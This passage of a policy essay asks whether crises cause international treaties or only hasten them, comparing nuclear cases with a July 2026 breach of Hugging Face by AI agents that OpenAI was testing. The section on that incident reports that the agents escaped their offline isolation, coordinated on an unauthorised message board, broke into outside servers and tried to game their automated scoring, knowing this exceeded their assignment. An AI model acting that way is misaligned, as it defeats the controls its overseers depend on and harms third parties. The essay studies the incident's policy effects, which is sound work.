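| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No treaty | Model agreements | Nearly 5 years to the first guidelines | Helped to prepare the texts of 1986 | Moderate |
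| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two conventions | Yes, as guidelines | 5 months | Cause, if a ten-year delay counts as failure | Moderate |
| Iraq's programme, 1991 | Additional Protocol | No | About 6 years | Probably a cause | Low to moderate |
| Fukushima, 2011 | No treaty | Existing conventions | 6 months to the action plan | Neither | High |

### What an existing draft tells us

A draft written before a crisis can show that agreement was coming, but governments may have no intention of signing it. The Chernobyl conventions had years of preparation behind them and took only five months to adopt. Judged by that preparation alone, the accident would be one of the clearest examples of a shock that only sped up an agreement. Yet before the accident, the governments that had the guidelines were refusing to make them binding.

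A draft can also help a shock cause an agreement, because governments' attention does not last. If governments are barely interested in an agreement, with a monthly rate of 0.2 percent and 24 months to the closing date, the chance of an agreement is about 5 percent. Suppose an accident makes them willing for six months, and during that time adds 25 percentage points to the monthly rate once there is a text to discuss. If they already have a draft, they can use all six months, and the accident raises the chance by 74 percentage points. If they spend the first five months writing one, only one month is left and the gain is 21 points.

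The accident would have a smaller effect if governments had already wanted the agreement and had a draft, so that the monthly rate was 6 percent beforehand. The same accident with the same six months of attention would then add only 18 percentage points to the chance of an agreement, because one was already 76 percent likely. The draft is equally useful in both cases, but in this one the accident mostly brings the agreement forward.

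The numbers are invented, and the Iraq case is a reason not to take the mechanism too literally. Governments had no draft then and took six years to respond, but new discoveries kept their attention on the issue. A draft seems to affect how fast governments can respond more than whether they respond at all.

What governments were saying about the text just before the shock is therefore a better guide to whether the shock caused the agreement or only brought it forward. In 1985 most governments were declining to turn the guidelines on assistance into a binding agreement, so they had to change their position after Chernobyl. In the autumn of 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev both said they wanted a partial test ban but disagreed about one condition. That puts the test ban somewhere between Chernobyl and the hotline, which is partly why it is so uncertain whether the crisis caused it.

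## Applying the test to the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Nobody knows yet whether it will lead to a treaty, so any verdict is provisional. But we can record where governments stood before the breach while the outcome is still unknown, which historians of the Cuban missile crisis cannot do.

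### What the agents did

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, using versions with weaker safeguards than those its customers use. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. By 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and they obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later.

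METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for a way to fool the automatic scoring. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. Agents joined even though they recognised the attack was outside their assignment.

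METR's inquiry mostly covered the week from 7 to 13 July and left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own research computers. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" because the agents had bypassed technical controls, worked together without permission and taken "dangerous actions that no human directed". The company expects other developers' models, including those anyone can download, to have similar abilities soon.

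The actual harm was small, and OpenAI could probably have prevented it. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but no such monitoring was running on these tests. The incident therefore looks somewhat like Three Mile Island, which exposed failures that one country could fix alone. A government that wants to avoid a treaty can argue that OpenAI only needs to monitor its tests.

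### Which agreement would count

The outcome to judge is an agreement that legally obliges at least the United States and China not to build or use frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, in some specified way. Both countries have to be in it because most of the activity it is meant to limit could otherwise continue. The test ban needed both superpowers for the same reason.

A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would count. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested one to the UN Security Council in September, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A duty to report incidents would not count, because it doesn't forbid anything. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI doesn't count either. It binds the countries that ratify it, but it sets no limit on frontier models and does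 not include China.

National and state laws are separate outcomes from a treaty. A California law can change what OpenAI does without bringing a treaty any closer, and it might even make a treaty seem less urgent.

The closing date is harder to estimate. In *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen 2026), Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's minister for digitalisation, tells the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that the research frontier lies with a few companies in a few countries. A treaty that works by restraining those companies would lose much of its purpose once many others could build the same systems. If OpenAI is right about how fast its rivals are catching up, that may happen within months for the hacking skills in this incident. It could be years away for more dangerous abilities that no model has yet.

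### What was under way before July

Three American states, including California and New York, had already acted or were close to doing so. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, became law in September 2025 and came into force in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which has similar aims, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

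The Illinois legislature very probably passed SB 315 before the agents reached Hugging Face, because it normally finishes its regular session at the end of May. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), dates the signing to July 2026, the month of the breach, and describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. A list of AI laws arranged by date could therefore mislead readers by making SB 315 look like the first response to the breach.

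Much less existed internationally. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. It gave examples of possible red lines but no treaty text, and its signatories could not commit any government, so it was not a live proposal by the standard used for the test ban offers. The UN General Assembly had also set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, but neither can make rules.

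American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a policy statement, not a treaty. There is no sign that the two governments had begun to negotiate a limit on frontier models by July 2026.

The first international summit on AI safety took place in Britain in November 2023, 32 months before the breach. Treating those months like the 48 months of test ban talks gives a monthly rate of 1.6 percent if we add half an event, and 3.1 percent if we add a whole one. Both are too high, because the test ban negotiators were at least trying to write a treaty. A rate of 0.5 to 1 percent a month seems more reasonable, though it is little better than a guess. At that rate, the chance of a binding limit within five years would be between 26 and 45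 percent without the breach.

### The statements of September

On 21 September, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version on the Finnish president's website has signatures from 20 countries and from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The signers asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification.

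They wrote that AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", which matches OpenAI's account of the July breach almost point by point. They did not mention OpenAI or Hugging Face, but they very likely had the breach in mind.

Their second reason was that scientists and executives were warning about the pace of development. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen link the appeal to a recent call by Amodei to slow down, which the heads of OpenAI and xAI had supported. Those warnings might have come without the breach, or the breach might have prompted some of them. The quarrel between Moscow and Beijing raised the same difficulty.

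The breach probably brought this appeal forward. World leaders issue statements on AI fairly often, especially around the General Assembly in September, and requests for testing and incident reports were already familiar. Without the breach, Støre and Stubb would have had a weaker argument for an international institution and might have found fewer signers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

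Two days later the Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI. The Council had already debated the subject in July 2023 and September 2025, so it might well have met again without the breach. The breach more likely affected the choice of speakers. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, among the four people due to brief the Council.

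The meeting also produced the clearest evidence about the prospects for a treaty. According to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), the United States rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared global governance. Two months after the breach, the American objection remained.

### Washington and Beijing

On 25 September, two days after the Council meeting, the White House announced that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". It was unclear which incidents would count as serious, or what each side would tell the other.

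A channel is cheap and requires neither side to give up any technology, so the two governments would probably have created one eventually. In that case the breach, if it had any effect, brought the channel forward. The evidence for this is weaker than it is for the hotline of 1963. Diplomats are known to have discussed faster communication before the missile crisis, but there is little equivalent evidence for the AI channel. Both governments called the meeting planned for November the "next" one, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also does so in its account of the Chinese position. The word might mean that the dialogue was older than the breach, but it might equally refer to the talks that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had held with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit.

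Neither announcement, as reported, mentions Hugging Face, so it is too early to say what the breach contributed. That may not become clear until officials publish memoirs or records.

In November Bessent explained the purpose of the dialogue in more detail. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides would share testing methods at their next meeting, in Shenzhen. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a fuller version of the same report, says that Trump was reluctant at the September summit to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

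Trump's public remarks changed more than his policy did. In mid-September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. By early November, Reuters reported, he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The breach may have contributed to the softer tone, but so may many other events that autumn, and there is no sign yet that the US government would accept a binding limit.

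### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France launched on 9 November, is the most detailed of the international responses. Governments and companies both signed it, though accounts of who did so differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies:

- **Countries:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
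- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs and Domyn.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions. If the Dutch list is right, three of the governments missing from the September appeal had joined the Paris Call.

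Much of the groundwork for the Paris Call was older than the breach. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) lists five earlier efforts it builds on, including the G7's Hiroshima process, which began in 2023, and the safety commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It also lists the September appeal and the Security Council meeting, so if the breach influenced those, it indirectly influenced the Paris Call.

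Macron launched the declaration on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference where he had also launched the Paris Call on cybersecurity in 2018. Some kind of French declaration on AI in November 2026 was therefore quite likely even without the breach.

The terms show more of the breach's influence. Developers promised to have ways of shutting down their models "including during training and internal use", a natural request after a breach that began in an internal test. The signers also want to share information quickly about "AI control incidents". The text doesn't mention July, and people had worried about both problems for years, so the terms suggest the breach's influence but don't prove it. The best verdict is that the breach brought the declaration forward and probably made parts of it more specific.

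The Paris Call came a little under four months after OpenAI's disclosure, but the timing alone is very weak evidence that one led to the other. If serious incidents happened at random, once every six months on average, about half of all declarations would follow one within four months by chance.

The Paris Call is also not the outcome we are looking for, because it isn't a treaty and, as Stanciuc points out, it sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth.

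### The UN Secretary-General's deadline

At the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about "serious incidents and near misses". He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

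The next day he told the Security Council to use the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue for this purpose, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The General Assembly had created both bodies eleven months before the breach.

Guterres had been making similar proposals since 2023, when he spoke favourably of an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, so the breach probably had little effect on what he asked for. The one-year deadline and the Barbados summit may be responses to the events of 2026, but his second term ends on 31 December, which is another good reason to make a final appeal. His successor will have to pursue the proposal.

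### Where the effect is clearest

The breach had its clearest effect on OpenAI itself. The company paused a type of training on its newest models and listed the training delays among its responses to the incident. In late August, its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. But OpenAI also gave a second reason for tightening its safeguards, the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model, so some of the changes would have come anyway.

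On 16 November California sued OpenAI, claiming that the breach was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The state could not have made this claim without the breach, though it might still have sued an AI company over something else.

In the table, "new" means the response would probably not have happened without the breach, and "brought forward" means something similar would probably have come later.

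| Response | Under way before July 2026? | Do those responsible cite the breach? | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes, both signed in 2025 | No, they came first | Unaffected | High |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Very probably passed | The bill very probably came first | Unaffected | Fairly high |
| OpenAI's pause in training | No sign of it | Yes | New | Fairly high |
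| September appeal | The ideas were | Yes, but not by name | Brought forward | Low to moderate |
| US-China incident channel | Talks on AI, but perhaps not the channel | Not in the announcements | Too early to say | |
| Trump's softer tone | No | Unclear | Too early to say | |
| Paris Call | In part | Not by name | Brought forward, with some terms perhaps new | Low to moderate |
| California's lawsuit | No | Yes | New | High |
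| Guterres's call | Yes, since 2023 | Only incidents in general | Probably unaffected | Low to moderate |
| Binding international limit | No draft and no talks | None exists | Too early to say | |

The responses most clearly linked to the breach came from the company that caused it and the state where that company is based. The international responses are easier to explain without the breach, and none is binding.

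### How much the lack of a treaty tells us

There was no binding limit by 5 December, about four and a half months after the disclosures, but this is only weak evidence that the breach had no effect. Suppose the baseline rate is 0.5 percent a month, and that at first it seems equally likely that the breach had no effect or that it tripled the rate. The chance of no treaty by now would be 98 percent in the first case and 93 or 94 percent in the second. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the breach had no effect rises only from 50 to 51 percent.

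The evidence against a very large effect is stronger. If the breach had added 25 percentage points to the monthly rate, as in the earlier invented example of an accident that made governments willing to sign, the chance of no treaty by now would be about 32 percent. Starting again from even odds, the absence of a treaty raises the chance that the breach had no effect to 76 percent. So the breach probably did not have the effect on AI treaties that Chernobyl had on nuclear accident treaties, for which governments already had guidelines to work from.

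If a treaty does come soon, the case that the breach caused it will be stronger than the case that the missile crisis caused the test ban, because the two governments in 1962 were already much closer to agreement before their crisis. Without the breach, a 0.5 percent monthly chance of an agreement would leave a 74 percent chance of none in the next five years. Tripling the monthly chance for one year would raise the five-year chance of an agreement by about 8 percentage points, and most of the agreements this produced would not otherwise have come in that time.

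The first date to check is 31 December, the deadline in the red lines appeal, which governments will almost certainly miss. That date is followed by the British presidency of the G20, during which Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to broker a global agreement on AI, and by Guterres's deadline in November 2027. The most useful evidence would be an American document that accepts the kind of controls Washington rejected on 23 September and cites the breach as a reason.

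## Choosing what to prepare before an AI incident

Anyone working toward a binding limit on frontier AI has to decide what to do before the next serious incident. That choice depends partly on whether incidents cause agreements or only bring them forward. If an agreement is coming anyway, an incident mostly affects when governments sign whatever text they have by then. The best use of effort is then to draft terms, develop ways to verify them and build trusted channels between governments. If it takes an incident to produce an agreement, that work could sit unused for years, and more depends on being ready to act when an incident happens.

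Whether an incident causes an agreement or only brings it forward matters less when the closing date is near, because the timing may then determine whether there is a useful agreement at all. It therefore helps to estimate the closing date before deciding what to prepare.

### What could set a closing date for AI

A useful agreement might become impossible once AI systems are too capable for anyone to restrain, countries depend on them too heavily to switch them off, or the hardware for building them is too widespread to monitor.

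The worry about capability mostly concerns AI systems that can do AI research themselves. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, warn that such systems might produce superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, within months or a few years. They cite 2025 forecasts by Eli Lifland and colleagues, with median dates for automated AI research between 2028 and 2033, roughly one to seven years from now. At 1 percent a month, the higher of the two baseline rates suggested earlier for an AI limit, the chance of an agreement by then is between 12 and 57 percent.

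Automated research would make an agreement harder to reach, though not immediately impossible. Scher and colleagues point out that governments would then have to control how people use existing systems as well as how they train new ones. Governments would be less likely to accept these more intrusive terms.

Dependence would probably lower the monthly rate gradually instead of ending the chance on a particular date. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, Chatham House, 2026) cites two estimates that show how uncertain the pace of dependence is. The International Monetary Fund thinks AI will eventually affect almost 40 percent of jobs, while the economist Daron Acemoglu expects it to raise productivity by only about 0.5 percent over ten years. If Acemoglu is right, most countries could still give up the newest systems in the early 2030s with fairly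 little economic loss. Giving them up might be much harder for a few essential services, especially if they all relied on the same supplier.

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement that would ban training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. But researchers have historically needed only about a third as much computation each year to get the same ability. At that pace, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and the agreement would no longer require approval or monitoring. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, this would take about two and a half years.

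The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 top-end AI chips outside monitored facilities. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. After three years, the limit would have to be below one chip to give the same protection. Ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous too, and Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those or should want to, so their draft restricts research as well as hardware. They also worry about sudden jumps in progress. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of normal progress.

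There may also be no deadline for reaching a useful agreement. Countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty 23 years after Hiroshima, and it was still worth having. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If AI is similar, agreement might become easier once both sides have dangerous systems. Whether there is a deadline also depends on what the agreement forbids. A ban on using AI to design biological weapons would stay useful as long as anyone could break it, but a ban on creating superintelligence would be too late once somebody had created it.

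The forecasts can't settle this because they date a technical achievement, not the end of diplomacy. But they do suggest that ordinary negotiation could be too slow. Wilkinson and colleagues think binding global action to stop autonomous systems from escalating a crisis is "decades away at best".

### Three uses of the same effort

An invented example shows how the best choice depends on the time left and on how often incidents happen. Suppose that without an incident, governments have a 0.5 percent chance of agreeing each month. A usable incident, meaning one that is alarming, clearly involves AI and comes before the closing date, happens every two years on average. Each one has a 10 percent chance of leading straight to an agreement. With the same effort, a planner could do one of the following:

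- **Raise the baseline:** increase the monthly chance of agreement without an incident from 0.5 to 0.75 percent.
- **Strengthen the response:** increase the chance that a usable incident leads to an agreement from 10 to 20 percent.
- **Postpone the closing date:** gain 12 more months.

A 10 percent chance every 24 months adds about 0.42 percentage points to the monthly rate, bringing it to 0.92 percent. The earlier formula for the chance of an agreement before the closing date then gives the first two rows of the table. The last two rows assume a usable incident only once every ten years.

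| Time left | Usable incidents | Chance with no extra effort | Gain from raising the baseline | Gain from strengthening the response | Gain from postponing the closing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Every 2 years | 20% | 5 points | 8 points | **8 points** |
| 120 months | Every 2 years | 67% | 9 points | **13 points** | 3 points |
| 24 months | Every 10 years | 13% | 5 points | 2 points | **6 points** |
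| 120 months | Every 10 years | 50% | **13 points** | 5 points | 3 points |

(The best choice in each row is in bold. In the top row, postponing wins by less than one point.)

When time is short, postponing the closing date should take priority, because an extra year is a large share of the time available. With ten years left, an extra year matters much less, and the choice between strengthening the baseline and strengthening the response depends on how often usable incidents happen. In this example, strengthening the response is better if they happen more often than once every 40 months, however much time is left.

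These results depend on all three efforts being possible, and postponing the closing date may be the hardest. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the planner could gain only six months instead of twelve, postponing would fall to last place in the top row. If China stopped too, the planner might gain a couple of years before somebody else caught up, but that would require much of the agreement the planner is trying to get.

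Raising the baseline can also take too long. If a new verification method were ready only after 18 months, it would add about one percentage point over a 24-month horizon instead of five.

The example also assumes that governments might agree without an incident. If they never would, whatever anyone drafted, trying to raise the baseline rate would achieve nothing. Strengthening the response to incidents would still increase the chance of an agreement from 39 to 63 percent, given ten years and a usable incident every two years. Incidents are most clearly a cause in this case. If the baseline rate were instead 3 percent a month, an agreement within ten years would be about 98 percent likely, and preparation could do little except bring it forward or improve its terms.

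A good draft might both make an agreement more likely in ordinary times and speed up the response to an incident. If it brought three-quarters of the benefit that a specialised effort would bring to each, it would do better than either specialised effort if usable incidents came every two years, and as well as the better of them if they came every ten. Since nobody knows how often incidents will happen, this is a fairly strong reason to start with a draft.

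### Verification and trusted channels

The United States and China object to a binding limit for different reasons. Wilkinson and colleagues say that Washington prefers to protect its AI companies from regulation, while Beijing cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its companies' training processes or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would therefore be useful to develop a way to show, without revealing what a data centre is running, that it is not training a banned model. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have physical access to the chips, then move to tamper-resistant devices on the chips, which would require fewer inspections.

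Better verification might also answer part of the American objection to slowing AI development. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Donald Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown on the grounds that it would help China catch up. That is a good argument against the United States stopping alone, but a weaker one against a joint halt if Washington could check that China had stopped too. It would still partly apply, because a joint halt would keep the United States from extending its lead.

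The American and Chinese governments have made more progress on channels between them. On 20 September, five days before they announced their incident channel, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The American announcement of the channel, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to "SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, while the Chinese announcement refers to "AI incidents". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

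The wording may be harmless, since Trump simply prefers that name for AI. The more practical gap is that, as of mid-November, public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Officials could settle these questions now without agreeing to limit anything.

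Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement is broader than the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. It doesn't limit frontier models, but it suggests that the two governments are becoming willing to agree to more on narrower issues.

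### Treaties that wait for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaties that they can adopt quickly after an AI crisis. Governments would agree on the scope, main obligations and wording, and write the text in modules so they could use the parts that fit the crisis. Existing institutions would enforce the treaties where possible. Governments would also agree on red lines beforehand, and crossing one, for instance by using AI to design a biological weapon, would trigger specific procedures.

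Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added a group of industrial gases called HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. An American-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it, which shows that a draft can remain usable until the politics change. However, the paper does not mention a crisis that changed the politics, so we can learn little about shocks from this example.

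A larger problem is that the questions governments would postpone may be the ones that prevent an agreement. The paper suggests that they could draft a treaty early by leaving difficult questions about enforcement, sharing the costs and limits on sovereignty for later. Disagreement over inspection held up the test ban for years, and the August 1962 draft was still usable in 1963 largely because it required no inspections. If an AI treaty's enforcement section were left blank, ministers would have to negotiate the hardest part just after a crisis, when they had the least time. Drafters would do better to start with verification, or to look for a limit that needs very little of it.

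Wilkinson and colleagues also propose giving AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, formal powers in a crisis. They cite the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack, when Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre could coordinate the response because people trusted its expertise. They want emergency powers that take effect under conditions set in advance and whose use courts can review, as well as ways for developers to shut down dangerous systems. These measures could reduce the harm from an incident even if no treaty followed.

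The paper compares the financial crisis of 2007–08 with COVID-19 and concludes that a crisis is more likely to produce international rules if it harms all the major powers equally and falls in a field with trusted experts and existing institutions. The financial crisis hit all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, and central banks already had the authority to act. COVID-19 officially killed more than 7 million people, but governments disputed its origin and blamed each other. By the paper's standard, the breach of Hugging Face was a poor candidate for producing international rules because most of the harm fell on one company.

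### Five conditions and the first 72 hours

People who study warning shots have drawn up a similar list from accidents, pandemics and the ozone hole. It says that an incident is more likely to lead to an international agreement if five things are in place:

- an institution that can bring governments together and draft a text
- clear evidence of what caused the incident
- harm that crosses borders
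- governments whose interests point the same way
- a solution they can adopt quickly.

The ozone hole fits the list well. Chemical companies had resisted limits on ozone-destroying gases for about ten years when scientists discovered the hole in 1985. By then the UN's environment programme had a framework for negotiations, and the American company DuPont was developing profitable substitutes. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The case shows that preparation can change the interests of a treaty's opponents as well as provide a text, though it is hard to think of an equally profitable substitute for frontier AI.

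The list of conditions is less useful for prediction. Whether governments' interests align is close to what we want to predict, and a researcher who knows that a treaty followed will more easily find shared interests in the period before it. The missile crisis also fits the list badly, because it did very little physical harm across borders, yet the test ban came nine months later. Either some of the conditions are unnecessary, or the crisis contributed less to the treaty than people think.

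Some AI safety researchers also propose preparing for the first 72 hours after an incident. They would decide in advance who explains it to the public, who briefs officials, what to ask governments for and whom to contact abroad. They think the first plausible explanation tends to stick, so people quickly come to see an incident as either one company's mistake or a sign of a wider problem.

Preparing contacts and briefings takes little effort, and it could help. But the cases here give no strong reason to think that the first three days decide whether a treaty follows. Governments took five months to adopt the Chernobyl conventions, and Khrushchev dropped his main condition for a test ban at least five months after the missile crisis. Explaining an incident too early is also risky. OpenAI disclosed its role in the July breach five days after Hugging Face reported the breach, so a confident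 account from the first 72 hours could easily have blamed the wrong people. It would be safer to use that time to preserve evidence and ask for an independent investigation, and to save detailed policy proposals for the following weeks.

### A draft agreement on superintelligence

The most complete draft agreement available is the one Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition and govern it through an executive council that could later admit other countries. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would find existing AI chips, and inspectors would monitor their use. The agreement would also forbid research that could lead to superintelligence or make the limits harder to verify. Countries could respond to violations with sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt the offending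 project.

The proposed training limit is below the computation used for some models that already existed in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about four times as much computation as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train larger ones. The paper acknowledges that its plan would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk exposing sensitive information. It argues that the danger of human extinction justifies this, and that the halt might need to last for decades.

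The draft by Scher and colleagues is not yet a live offer in the sense used for the test ban, because no government is considering it. They acknowledge that the political will does not exist. Unlike the August 1962 draft, theirs would also require some of the most intrusive inspection the two countries have ever accepted.

The draft is still useful because it shows which technical problems, such as locating the chips, would need solving before governments could sign. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures. An incident that made governments willing to act for only a few months might be enough for an early stage, even if not for the full agreement. The risk is that governments would then stop at that stage.

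### Why relying on incidents is risky

None of these proposals recommends causing an incident. Wilkinson and colleagues say crises are not desirable and call their approach "second-best" because they would prefer governments to agree beforehand. The proponents of the 72-hour plan say they are not asking anyone to cause a warning shot. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also advises against waiting and hoping for a minor catastrophe.

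A usable incident may not come in time. In the invented example, if one comes every two years on average, there is a 37 percent chance of none in the next 24 months. If one comes every ten years on average, that chance is 82 percent.

*Will there be warning shots?* gives reasons to expect few usable warnings. A system intelligent enough to threaten everyone would be unlikely to make a clumsy mistake that gave people a chance to stop it, so the warning would have to come from a weaker system. People might then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. The public might also get used to a series of small incidents, each only slightly worse than the last.

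This argument may be too pessimistic, because governments sometimes react strongly to a danger that an event only loosely illustrates. One example, from the supplement itself, is the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some officials already wanted to remove the Iraqi government, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. The example supports preparing in advance, but it is an uncomfortable model because a frightened government may also adopt a policy that has little to do with the danger.

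An incident could start an arms race instead of leading to restraint. A government that sees what an AI system can do may decide that it needs a better one before its rival gets one. Suppose that in the example each usable incident has a 10 percent chance of producing an agreement, but also a 20 percent chance of starting a race that rules out an agreement. With ten years left and an incident every two years, the risk of a race lowers the chance of an agreement from 67 to 46 percent. With no incidents, the chance would be 45 percent, so on these numbers incidents barely raise it.

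A hurried agreement may also be weak. The Chernobyl conventions, for example, left out accident prevention. A similarly rushed AI agreement might require incident reports but not restrict the development of dangerous systems. It might also reassure the public enough that pressure for a stronger agreement disappeared.

This possibility can reverse the ranking in the table. Suppose that an agreement reached straight after an incident is worth half as much as one negotiated calmly, and that governments sign only one. In the row with ten years left and frequent incidents, raising the baseline is then equivalent to adding 10 percentage points to the chance of a full-value agreement, and strengthening the response is equivalent to adding only about 3. Strengthening the response would lead to more agreements after incidents, but some would replace better ones that governments would have signed later.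 Taking time doesn't guarantee a strong text. Wilkinson and colleagues complain that the Pandemic Agreement, which health ministers adopted years after COVID-19 began, leaves commitments on access to vaccines non-binding or missing.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the main objections to doing so. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, and it changes quickly and unpredictably. Private companies develop much of it, and experts disagree about its risks.

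Three leaders could agree to the 1963 test ban because each government controlled its own tests. A limit on AI, however, would restrict companies that expect to earn a great deal from their next model. The test ban also allowed underground testing to continue, and an AI limit with a similar exception might do little to reduce the danger.

Detection is the difference that should most affect planning. Governments could detect open-air nuclear tests from abroad by collecting debris, but a training run leaves no debris. Investigators can look for large data centres by their heavy electricity use and need for specialised chips, but they can't tell from these signs what the chips are doing. An AI agreement would therefore probably have to solve the kind of verification problem that the partial test ban avoided.

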